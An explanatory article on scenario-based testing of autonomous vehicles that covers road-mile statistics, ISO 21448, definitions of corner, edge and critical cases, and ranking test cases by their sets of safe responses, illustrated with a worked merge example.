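# Corner cases and critical cases in testing autonomous vehicles

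## What a driving test consists of, and why road miles are not enough

An autonomous vehicle can drive without a human at the controls, at least on some roads and in some weather. Before releasing one, its developers need evidence that it drives safely. They can get some evidence by driving it in ordinary traffic and counting crashes, but serious crashes are so rare per mile that developers also test it in situations they choose. Some of these are corner cases, unusual combinations of conditions that testers seek out to make the system fail. Others are critical cases, which testers grade by difficulty so that passing a hard one supports a claim about a whole class of situations.

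### The parts of a test

The autonomous driving system is the hardware and software that drives the vehicle. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical system. It uses a detailed map and data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite positioning to work out where the vehicle is, what surrounds it and where those things will move next. A planning module then picks a short trajectory, and a control module turns that into steering, throttle and braking. Testers can check one component alone, for instance by feeding altered images to the object detector, but they then miss failures caused by interactions between components.

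A driving test might start with a car on a side road, waiting to merge onto a priority road, where the traffic already on the road has right of way. The car under test is called the ego vehicle. Its operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions its developers designed it for, which might be two-lane roads with limits up to 80 km/h, by day, dry or wet but free of ice. A merge on black ice falls outside that domain. Many test methods also assume nominal conditions. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) includes among these working brakes and steering, clear road markings and other drivers who obey the traffic rules.

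The same paper defines a scenario as a sequence of states, each recording the position and speed of the ego vehicle and of every other moving object on a fixed map of the road. The tester supplies part of the scenario, called the test case, which consists of the ego vehicle's starting state and the whole sequence of states of everything around it. For the merge, the test case is the ego vehicle standing at the give-way line, plus the movements of the car coming along the priority road. The ego vehicle's own movements are its response. An oracle, usually a program, then checks the finished scenario against each required property and returns "pass" or "fail".

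*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows an older industry definition in which a test case is a scenario together with its pass/fail criteria. Keeping those criteria (the oracle) separate lets a tester judge one run by several standards. For example, if the ego vehicle pulls out and the approaching driver has to brake, the run passes under an oracle that counts only collisions but may fail under one that also enforces right of way.

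### From a sentence to a scenario that runs

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, named and defined in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "the ego vehicle merges from a side road in front of an approaching car". Experts can discuss it, but it is not precise enough to run in a simulator. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. The approaching car might travel at 10 to 25 m/s and be 40 to 200 m away when the ego vehicle starts to move, on a road with a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.9. The engineer may add probability distributions, or conditions that tie parameters together. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, such as 20 m/s, 100 m and 0.8, and only concrete scenarios can be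 run as tests.

One logical scenario yields infinitely many concrete ones, so somebody has to choose which to test. Even a coarse grid for the merge, with steps of 1 m/s, 5 m and 0.1, gives 3,696 combinations. Adding a second approaching car with its own speed and distance raises the count to nearly two million.

"Concrete" can also mean two things. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that are concrete at the level of trajectories from those that are concrete at the level of attributes. In the merge, the approaching car's starting speed is an attribute, and fixing it doesn't determine what that car does once the ego vehicle pulls out, whereas fixing its full trajectory does.

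Testers can run the merge in three settings. On a public road they control almost nothing and have to wait for a suitable car to come along. On a closed course they direct the other vehicles. In simulation they control everything, including the weather and the map, and a crash does no physical damage. Some simulations include the vehicle's physical hardware (hardware-in-the-loop), while others use only software. Replaying recorded traffic is an inexpensive option, but the recorded cars don't react to the autonomous system. Suppose that in the recording a human driver waited at the line and the priority car drove past. If the autonomous system pulls out instead, the recorded car drives on as though nothing were there. Zhong and colleagues note that such replays soon become unrealistic once the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path.

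In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A proposed UN technical regulation on the same systems, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires testing in all three settings (virtual, track and real-world). Manufacturers must also show that their virtual tools are credible, as UN News (2026) reported.

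### Measuring a near miss

Most merges end without a collision, but a tester still wants to know how close the vehicles came. Surrogate safety measures are numbers used as a proxy for crash risk. The most widely used is time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). It is the time until two road users collide if both move as a motion model predicts. If the model predicts no collision, the value is infinite.

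Suppose the approaching car is travelling at a steady 20 m/s and is 100 m short of the conflict area, the 4 m stretch of lane that both vehicles will pass through. The ego vehicle pulls out and accelerates at 2 m/s². Four seconds later, its rear bumper leaves the conflict area at 8 m/s, with the approaching car 24 m behind it. The gap is closing at 12 m/s, so the time to collision is 24/12 = 2 seconds if both speeds stay constant. If the model assumes instead that the ego vehicle keeps accelerating, the time to collision for the same situation is about 2.5 seconds.

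Time to collision works best when one vehicle follows another. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, reports that the metric's validity drops sharply at intersections under most motion models. While the ego vehicle is still turning out of the side road, a model may predict that the two cars will miss each other by a fraction of a second. Time to collision is then infinite, as it would be on an empty road.

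Post-encroachment time works better in that situation. It is the interval between the moment one road user leaves the conflict area and the moment the other enters it. Here the ego vehicle leaves after 4 seconds and the other car, having covered its 100 m, arrives after 5, so the post-encroachment time is 1 second. The tester can calculate it from the record of the run without predicting anything, but only after the event. It also leaves out what happens next, in this case a car closing in on a slower one.

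Neither number is enough to judge whether the driving was safe. Even at two seconds, the driver behind can avoid contact by braking gently, at a little over 1 m/s², if they brake at once and the ego vehicle keeps accelerating. Li and colleagues stress the difference between an observed violation and a risk inferred from a surrogate measure.

### What road miles can prove

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate its safety through road testing alone.

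Let F be the probability of a failure, here a death, in any one mile. If F stays constant and the miles are independent of one another, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n. Now ask how large F could be while still leaving a 5% chance of so clean a record:

(1 − F)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For very small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so F ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n miles with no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

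In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles, all free of deaths. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In the roughly six years to 2015, Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, less than 0.5% of that distance.

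The figure of 275 million miles assumes that no deaths occur along the way. If one does, the same reasoning puts the requirement at about 435 million. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, although strictly speaking each software update puts a new driver on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that updates and changing surroundings can break this assumption.

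The bound also shows only that the vehicle is no worse than people, and showing that it is better takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock suppose that the vehicles' true death rate is 20% below the human rate, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. They require 95% confidence (at most a 5% risk of declaring the vehicles better when they are not) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real), and they treat the human rate as known exactly. The test would then require a little over 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred vehicles 518 years, and about 99 people would die during it at the assumed rate.

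People often quote the 11 billion figure without its conditions. Without the power requirement, it falls to 5 billion, but the test then has only an even chance of detecting the improvement. The 11 billion rises to 215 billion if the true improvement is 5% rather than 20%. The hypothesis under test is that the vehicles are no safer than human drivers, so rejecting it shows only that they are safer by some amount, not that they are 20% safer, as Zhong and colleagues and many others put it.

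Commoner events need fewer miles. These are Kalra and Paddock's figures, all at 95% confidence:

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures on the way | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
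| Show a rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A large fleet can reach some of the numbers in the right-hand columns, and crash records from deployed fleets now provide relevant evidence, but only after release. The human benchmark is also less certain in those columns, because people fail to report many minor crashes.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

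Another weakness of road miles is that most of them are routine. Zhao and colleagues describe mile-based testing as a random draw of concrete scenarios, each appearing as often as it does in traffic. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a fleet must drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of meeting a situation that arises once in 10 million miles. If the tester can already describe the situation, a simulator can produce it the same day.

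The industry's main framework for this is ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, because the specification has a gap or the technology has a limit, whereas the older ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed circuit. The example in ISO 21448 is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The circumstance that sets off such behaviour is called a triggering condition.

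The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead the system into hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the resulting areas, and the merge can illustrate each:

- Area 1, known and not hazardous: the priority road is empty and the ego vehicle joins it, as it has done in hundreds of tests.
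- Area 2, known and hazardous: engineers have found that heavy spray hides approaching cars from the sensors, and the ego vehicle sometimes pulls out in front of them.
- Area 3, unknown and hazardous: a motorcycle approaches with a low sun behind it, the cameras miss it, and nobody has thought to try this.
- Area 4, unknown and not hazardous: some odd arrangement of traffic that nobody has considered, and that the system would handle well.

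Developers try to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. When a test reveals an area 3 scenario, it becomes known and moves to area 2. Once a modification has cut its risk to an acceptable level, it moves to area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates discovery. Its simulator runs generated layouts and flags any in which the navigation software breaches a safety boundary, and engineers then work on the fix.

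Both moves call for chosen scenarios, because miles in area 1 mostly confirm what the developers already know. To check a fix for the spray problem, engineers have to recreate the spray, the gap and the approaching car on demand and repeatedly, which they cannot do on public roads. To find the motorcycle case before a customer does, they have to search for it, and one method in the standard is to vary the parameters of a scenario, systematically or at random.

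Testing with chosen scenarios still requires statistics. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, while the risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. They read the standard as calling for an explicit evaluation of known scenarios and statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard offers no way to measure the size of the hazardous set, but suggests sixteen methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

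A search can also turn up faults that hardly affect safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal use. A tester who fixes only faults like these makes the vehicle hardly any safer, even after many repairs, whereas ordinary driving tends to expose the faults that cause failures most often first. In their models, neither approach is better in every case.

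## Telling a corner case from a critical case

In the earlier merge example, the approaching car travels at a steady 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² until it matches that speed. The ego vehicle can join the road without making the other driver brake only if the other car starts more than 112 m short of the conflict area. A tester who wants some margin starts the other car 130 m away, which leaves 18 m between the two vehicles at their closest. This is a critical case because few merges that the ego vehicle ought to attempt are harder, so if it goes and merges cleanly, the tester has some reason to expect the same at 150 m or 200 m.

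A second tester creates a corner case by putting a motorcycle 60 m away with a low sun behind it. The right decision is easy, since the ego vehicle only has to wait. The tester wants to know whether the cameras miss the motorcycle, and learns most if the ego vehicle pulls out.

Corner cases and critical cases serve different purposes. A tester looking for a weakness learns most from a failure, while one who wants to generalise learns most from a pass at the hardest point the vehicle can still manage. Li and colleagues come close to drawing this contrast, because they rank test cases by difficulty and examine what a tester can infer from a pass near the top. But they mention "corner cases" only as a name sometimes given to the extreme end of the ranking.

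Usage is not standardised. Participants at a European workshop on edge cases complained that the definition "is not consistent between communities", according to the notes in Kalisvaart (2021), *Topics to be addressed for edge cases*. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) reports that people take "critical scenario" to mean a hazardous, challenging or complex scenario, or a corner case. Some authors switch between the terms within a sentence. For example, *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) states that collecting corner cases from ordinary traffic takes so long because "safety-critical scenarios rarely happen" there.

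### Corner cases and edge cases

*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines corner cases as combinations of normal operating conditions, such as an iced-over road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers should expect each of these conditions, and only the combination may be rare. The paper defines an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention. Such a situation is rare only in a relative sense. It comes up often enough across a full fleet to be a problem, but the designers did not provide for it. The icy-road scene is an edge case only if the combination affects the system in some new way. If the system copes without special design work, the scene is just a corner case.

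An edge case need not be a corner case either. The same authors mention a light haze that a human driver would hardly notice but that makes the perception software fail. Haze alone is not a combination of conditions. It is an edge case because it triggers a defect that nobody expected, so a description of the weather is not enough to tell whether it qualifies. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, among reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. By the 2019 definition, that depends on the robotaxi. It may also depend on the date, because a situation stops being an edge case once engineers have identified and dealt with it.

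*Introducing Edge Cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021), the slides for the 2021 workshop, raises the same issue with the question of whether an edge case is always specific to the function under test. Some participants thought so. One wrote that an edge case for one vehicle model might not be one for another brand, and another wrote that situations critical for human drivers might not be critical for automated ones, or the reverse. If they are right, a shared catalogue of edge cases or a database of accidents involving human drivers is only a partial guide to where a particular system will fail.

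Other authors distinguish edge cases from corner cases by counting parameters. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, describe a proposal by Vater and colleagues in which an edge case has one parameter at an extreme value, such as exceptionally poor visibility. A corner case combines several conditions that are individually normal, such as moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking. Very thick fog over sheet ice fits neither definition, because two parameters are extreme. It would be an edge case under a 2019 terminology document from the standards bodies DIN and SAE, quoted by Kalisvaart, which allows "one or more" extreme parameters. The same document requires a corner case to challenge the system's capabilities, whereas Koopman, Kane and Black require only the combination of conditions.

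Vater and colleagues define edge cases by novelty as well as rarity. Electric scooters, for example, soon became common on city streets, but a system designed before they appeared might still have needed work to handle them. Rahmani and colleagues adopt this wider definition, then survey methods for finding both edge and corner cases, because so much of the literature uses the terms interchangeably.

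### Corner cases in camera images

Perception researchers define a corner case more narrowly. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a relevant object in a relevant location that the system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the camera image is unpredictable, but it rarely matters for driving. A pedestrian behaving erratically far from the vehicle's path doesn't matter either. A situation the system can predict is not a corner case, however dangerous it looks, because the paper assumes that the system will then take suitable action.

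The detector follows the definition closely. One neural network predicts the next video frame from the previous ones, and the difference between the predicted and actual frames measures surprise. A second network labels every pixel with one of nineteen classes. Only the eight classes of movable objects, such as person, car and bicycle, count as relevant. There is no class for bears, so the network would have to label a bear as something else. Handling unknown objects is left to a future version.

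Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, take over this definition and sort corner cases into five levels, from the easiest to detect (in theory) to the hardest:

- Pixel level: something spoils part or all of the image, such as a leaf on the windscreen or the glare of a setting sun.
- Domain level: the surroundings as a whole look different from the training data. There may be piles of snow along every street, or the car has come through the Channel Tunnel and everyone now drives on the left.
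- Object level: an unfamiliar thing appears, such as a bear in a residential street.
- Scene level: familiar things appear in an odd place or an odd quantity, such as a fallen tree on the road or a demonstration in the city centre.
- Scenario level: the difficulty shows only over a sequence of images, as when a car in the next lane cuts in without signalling.

The scenario level is divided further by whether the system has met the pattern before and whether it could lead to a collision. Overtaking a cyclist is "risky", meaning known but potentially dangerous. Joining a motorway for the first time is "novel", meaning unknown but harmless. A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer is "anomalous", meaning unknown and dangerous.

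The list is useful as a guide to what to film, which is part of its intended purpose, but some of its entries do not fit the definition well. A leaf on the windscreen is not an object in a relevant location on the road, and overtaking a cyclist is hardly unpredictable.

In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object to defining corner cases by example, because the examples are chosen for what people find difficult, without regard to what the system has learned from. They note that earlier work lists traffic jams as anomalies (Breitenstein and colleagues include one at rush hour), although the BMW and Daimler systems that let the driver stop supervising worked only in traffic jams.

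Their own definition refers to the training data. Let D be the set of images and labels on which the system has trained, and P_D their distribution. A new image x with label y is a corner case if and only if

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

A corner case is an input that resembles almost nothing in the training data, and it can be semantic or covariate. In a semantic corner case, the image as a whole looks familiar but part of it shows something new, such as an animal that appears nowhere in the data. In a covariate corner case, every object is of a known kind but the whole image looks different, as it does in fog.

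No two camera images are identical, so counting exact matches in the training data would make every new image a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues therefore have to estimate how dense the training data are around a new image, for example from its distance to the nearest training images in the network's internal representation, and then choose a threshold below which the density counts as "≈ 0".

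Under this definition, a condition such as fog stops being a corner case once the system has trained on enough examples of it. The system may still drive badly in fog, which a tester would want to know.

### Critical cases

Definitions of a critical case are based on danger. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers and defines critical scenarios as those that cause a potential risk of harm and need explicit consideration. Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity, and rarity is not itself a criterion.

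Suppose that sudden glare makes the camera software miss the vehicle ahead. If this lasts a single frame, the tracking software will probably fill the gap and nothing happens. If it lasts longer, the ego vehicle fails to brake, but it collides only if the vehicle ahead is close. The collision therefore requires both a triggering condition (the glare) and a "safety-critical operational situation" (the short distance). A method for finding critical scenarios may look for either or for the combination. This probably explains much of the confusion over names. Perception researchers mostly collect things like glare and call them corner cases, while those who test planning adjust distances and speeds and talk about critical scenarios.

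Li and colleagues treat criticality as a matter of degree. Among test cases on the same road layout, one is more critical than another if the positions and speeds of the other vehicles leave the ego vehicle less freedom to drive safely. Testers can therefore say that the merge at 130 m is harder than the merge at 200 m, which they could not do by only sorting scenarios into critical and non-critical.

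A provisional 2021 text from a UN working group, quoted by Kalisvaart, defines a critical scenario as one in which the system must perform an emergency manoeuvre to avoid or mitigate a collision, or must react to a system failure. (Its definition of an edge case follows Koopman's almost word for word.) The merge at 130 m is not critical by this definition, because a system that drives it well never needs an emergency manoeuvre. A brake fault on an empty road is critical, although Li and colleagues exclude equipment faults from their tests.

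The EU regulation quoted in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* distinguishes critical scenarios, where unexpected conditions call for emergency action, from "nominal" ones, which are regular and foreseeable. Under these definitions, a scenario cannot be both critical and nominal. Li and colleagues, however, require critical test cases to stay within nominal conditions, so that the vehicle has a fair chance. This difference in terminology can mislead anyone comparing sources.

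These researchers also disagree about how to treat other people's bad driving. Breitenstein and colleagues include among their corner cases a driver who ignores a stop sign and comes out of a side street hidden by houses. Li and colleagues would not count a resulting crash against the system, because the ego vehicle was entitled to assume that the other driver would stop. Zhang and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that the system should tolerate some misbehaviour and that its operational design domain should specify how much. They admit that nobody has a method for defining a domain completely, so this limit stays vague.

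### Six scenes

Suppose that a vehicle has trained on ordinary city driving in clear weather, including pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles but no aircraft, and that its operational design domain includes ice. Four of the definitions then give these answers:

| Scene | How common | Danger | Unpredictable relevant object in a relevant place? | Rare combination of normal conditions? | Nearly absent from the training data? | Potential risk of harm? |
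|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An aircraft crosses the camera's view of the sky | Rare | None | No | No | Yes | No |
| The ego vehicle crawls through an evening traffic jam | Common | Low | No | No | No | Hardly |
| The ego vehicle merges in front of a car that is only just far enough away | Common | High | No | No | No | Yes |
| Light haze makes the detector miss a car | Common | Low for people, high for this system | No | No | Yes | Yes |
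| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked trailer | Uncommon | High | Yes | Arguably | No | Yes |
| A pedestrian is in the roadway in heavy traffic, on ice, with a low sun | Rare | High | Only if the pedestrian moves unpredictably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The aircraft is rare, but Bolte and colleagues don't count it as a corner case because it is harmless. The training-data definition does include it. Rahmani and colleagues would call it an anomaly rather than an edge case, as they do any odd object too far from the road to cause trouble.

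The close merge is critical but common, and it meets none of the three tests for a corner case in the table. The other car does what the system predicts, and the training data contain many such merges. The merge is difficult because the system must judge distance and speed accurately enough. A tester who searched only for unusual scenes would miss it.

Perception researchers disagree about how to classify the pedestrian behind the trailer. Breitenstein and colleagues consider this an unknown situation, while Schmidt and colleagues describe a pedestrian jumping out from behind a car as risky but known. For Schmidt and colleagues, the problem is less recognising the pedestrian than slowing down near the parked vehicle before the pedestrian is visible.

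The icy road is both rare and dangerous, and it seems closest to what practitioners mean by a corner case. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) defines corner cases as extreme or rare scenarios in which the system may decide wrongly and cause a severe accident. One respondent in its survey wanted more scenes like a black animal suddenly crossing in front of a vehicle travelling at high speed in heavy fog at night. But whether the icy road counts as a corner case depends on the vehicle. If the operational design domain excludes ice, the scene is no longer a combination of normal conditions, and the vehicle should have avoided being there.

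### What a pass and a failure show

A failure in a corner case can disprove a claim that the system always behaves correctly. If the ego vehicle pulls out in front of the motorcycle, the system does not always give way when it should. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) states the general rule that one counterexample can refute a property, but no finite set of passed tests can prove that the property always holds.

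The failure has to be one that the vehicle could have avoided. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) points out that anyone can make a fast-moving car crash by having a very slow one cut in right in front of it. Even an avoidable failure doesn't give an accident rate, because it doesn't show how often the system will meet a motorcycle against a low sun. It also doesn't show which condition caused the failure. To find out, the engineers might repeat the run with the sun higher, then with a car in place of the motorcycle.

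If the ego vehicle waits for the motorcycle, the tester learns little. The cameras may have detected it, or the system may be so cautious that it would have waited at an empty junction too. Even if the vehicle waited for a good reason, it may not do so with a different combination of sun, motorcycle and distance. Passing the test after a repair is not much stronger evidence. Koopman, Kane and Black cite the "pesticide paradox" from software testing, in which debugging a program until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs those tests can find.

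A pass in a critical case can show more, but only with an extra assumption. The clean merge at 130 m supports a claim about merges at 150 m and 200 m only if a system that succeeds at a hard task also succeeds at easier ones of the same kind. Engineers have long relied on this assumption when testing computers under maximum load. According to Sifakis, experiments show that AI agents do not reliably behave this way, and a vehicle that gets through a complex intersection may still fail at a simpler one. The tester should therefore try some of the easier merges as well. The claim is also limited to cases in the same class, so a result for merging in clear weather does not apply to roundabouts or to merging in haze.

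A failure in a critical case is more serious when the case is easier. If the ego vehicle merges badly at 130 m, it may still merge well at 150 m, so the tester has to try easier cases to find where it starts to pass. A bad merge at 200 m is much more serious because, by the same assumption, the system will also fail harder cases, such as 130 m. If the assumption is false for this system, each result is evidence only about the case the tester ran.

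### The overlap between them

Corner cases and critical cases are arguably not separate kinds of case. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* sorts concrete scenarios into typical, critical and edge cases, but adds that the classes are not mutually exclusive, since typical scenarios and edge cases can also be critical. It describes critical edge cases as particularly desirable for safety work.

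Critical cases also expose weaknesses, as corner cases are meant to do. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) applied critical test cases to four open driving systems: Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots of the Carla and LGSVL simulators. The tests revealed major defects in all four, including accidents, software failures and traffic violations. Random simulation would have had difficulty finding these defects because they depended on finely tuned positions and speeds.

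The objection is right that one scene can be both a corner case and a critical case. A tester can create both in one run by putting the low sun behind the car at 130 m. But learning from a failure and generalising from a pass require different preparation. To learn from a failure, the tester needs only a run in which a safe response was possible, however the run was devised. To generalise from a pass, the tester also needs a scale of difficulty and must know that the run is near the top of it. When a search program happens upon a scenario that looks difficult and the system passes, the tester has no such scale and can claim only that the system passed that scenario.

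Some conditions are also much easier to rank by difficulty than others. Merging into a shorter gap is harder than merging into a longer one, and a tester can use simple mechanics to calculate when a merge becomes impossible. Haze, low sun and yellow raincoats have no comparable scale. A detector that copes with heavy rain may fail in light haze, and nobody can predict this from the weather. Testers can therefore hope to build critical cases for distances and speeds, but for much of what the sensors must handle, they can so far only search for corner cases.

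## Building critical cases and learning from a pass

Li and colleagues give a procedure for building a scale of difficulty for conflicts between vehicles and finding its upper end. The tester fixes the road layout, ranks the test cases by the safe responses they leave the ego vehicle, calculates the hardest case in which it can still safely go ahead, and tests around that case.

### Ranking cases by their safe responses

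Take two test cases, A and B, with the same road layout and the same starting state for the ego vehicle. Let S(A) and S(B) be the sets of responses (whole sequences of positions and speeds) that would be safe in each. B is at least as critical as A if

S(B) ⊆ S(A)

which means that every response that is safe in B would also be safe in A. For example, B might be the same merge as A with the approaching car 20 m closer. Whatever the ego vehicle can safely do in B it can also do in A, where it has other options as well.

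The same group had earlier used a looser definition. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) called one case more critical than another if having a safe response in the harder case implies having one in the easier case. Read literally, that makes any two cases with a safe response equally critical, so it cannot rank the cases testers most want to rank. Comparing whole sets avoids this problem.

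Working out these sets for arbitrary traffic can be as hard as designing an autopilot, so Li and colleagues restrict the traffic. The ego vehicle always has to give way. The other vehicles then only need to obey the traffic rules, and the tester can fix their movements in advance. Only two of them matter, one approaching on the road that the ego vehicle is about to join or cross and one ahead of the ego vehicle, past the point of conflict. In the hardest version, the approaching car drives at the speed limit and the car ahead stands still. A response that is safe in this case is also safe if the approaching car is slower or further away, or if the car ahead is further away or moving forward.

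### When it is safe to merge

The conditions for a merge use these symbols:

- x_e and v_e: the ego vehicle's distance from the merge point and its speed
- x_a: the approaching car's distance from the merge point
- vl: the speed limit on its road, at which it drives
- x_f: the distance from the merge point to the stationary car ahead
- B(v): the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop from speed v
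- TA(x, v): the time it needs to cover distance x, accelerating from speed v
- VA(x, v): the speed it has then reached

The ego vehicle can either wait or go. Waiting is safe if it can stop before the merge point:

B(v_e) ≤ x_e

(One line of the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) Going is safe under two conditions. The ego vehicle has to reach the merge point before the approaching car, which needs a time of x_a/vl to get there:

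TA(x_e, v_e) ≤ x_a/vl

It also has to be able to stop behind the stationary car from the speed it has built up:

B(VA(x_e, v_e)) ≤ x_f

The hardest case in which the ego vehicle can go is the one where both sides are equal in each of the last two conditions.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 m from the merge point at 5 m/s. It accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s², and the speed limit on the main road is 15 m/s. It can stop in 5²/(2 × 5) = 2.5 m, so waiting is safe. If it goes, the time t to the merge point follows from

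20 = 5t + t²

which gives t ≈ 2.6 seconds. The approaching car covers about 39 m in that time, so x_a must be at least 39 m. The ego vehicle arrives at √(5² + 2 × 2 × 20) ≈ 10.2 m/s and needs 10.5 m to stop, so x_f must be at least 10.5 m.

These limits assume that the ego vehicle accelerates as hard as it can. If the approaching car is 60 m away, the ego vehicle can instead hold 5 m/s and will need only 2.5 m beyond the merge point. With x_a = 60 m and x_f = 2.5 m, holding the speed is safe but accelerating is not. The reverse is true with x_a = 39 m and x_f = 10.5 m. Neither case can be ranked as harder than the other, so the ranking is a partial order.

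The condition on x_a is also generous. At 39 m the two cars reach the merge point at the same instant, which is safe only if they have no length. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* uses a stricter condition for merges, under which the approaching car must still have room to stop when the ego vehicle arrives:

B(vl) + vl × TA(x_e, v_e) ≤ x_a

If the approaching car also brakes at 5 m/s², the limit rises by 22.5 m to about 62 m. The merge at 130 m in the previous section followed another standard, under which the other driver never has to brake. A tester who reports a pass on "the hardest safe merge" has to say which condition defined it.

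### Passes that show nothing

At a steady 5 m/s, the ego vehicle reaches the merge point in 4 seconds. A car approaching at 15 m/s covers 60 m in that time, so if it starts further away, the ego vehicle gets there first without changing speed. A system that never noticed the other car would also pass the test, which Li and colleagues call false acceptance. Another of their examples is a green light that the vehicle can pass at its current speed, where careful and reckless driving look the same.

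They therefore want every test case to be one that the vehicle fails if it keeps its speed. In the example, that leaves approaching cars between 39 and 60 m away, a window of about 1.4 seconds. Ordinary traffic produces such a merge only by chance.

The 60 m limit again treats the conflict as a point. Li and colleagues also describe a version in which the cars can collide whenever both are within a distance d of the merge point. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and the approaching car drives at v_a, this happens when

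|x_e/v_e − x_a/v_a| ≤ d/v_e + d/v_a

With d = 5 m, a careless ego vehicle in the example collides with any car that starts between 40 and 80 m away, so a pass at 70 m shows that the ego vehicle was not careless. A tester who allows for the size of the vehicles has to move both ends of this range.

A vehicle can also pass by being too cautious. Waiting is always safe if the vehicle starts far enough back to stop, so a system that waited forever would never fail a safety check in these merges. The tester needs a second oracle, which many test methods leave out, to check whether the vehicle goes when it can.

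### Other ways to rank difficulty

Many testers rank cases by surrogate measures. They run the test, record the lowest time to collision and treat lower values as more critical. But that value depends on what the ego vehicle did. If the approaching car starts 45 m away, a system that waits never comes close to it and one that goes comes very close, so the same test case gets two different ranks. A low value also doesn't show that the vehicle had any safe way out.

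Two related measures avoid this dependence by covering all the ways a starting situation could develop. One is the worst value of the surrogate measure across these developments, and the other is the share of them that are safe. Testers usually have to estimate both by random sampling, which becomes inefficient over long sequences. Traffic density is much easier to calculate, but Li and colleagues point out that dense traffic is often slow, which can make it less dangerous.

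Drivable area comes closer to the ranking by safe responses. It is the area of road that the ego vehicle could still reach without a collision, added up over time. It depends on the test case and the vehicle's physical limits, not on what the system under test decides. Because it is a single number, testers can use it to rank any two cases on the same layout and can search for cases that make it small. Li and colleagues describe a method by Althoff and Lutz that searches for such cases in traffic moving at constant speed.

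Drivable area is limited as a measure because its size doesn't show where the free space is. One case might leave 40 m² free to the left of an obstacle, and another 60 m² to the right. A vehicle that passes the first case by steering left can't do the same in the second, so the pass doesn't carry over even though the second case has more room. A pass can carry over when every response that is safe in the first case is also safe in the second.

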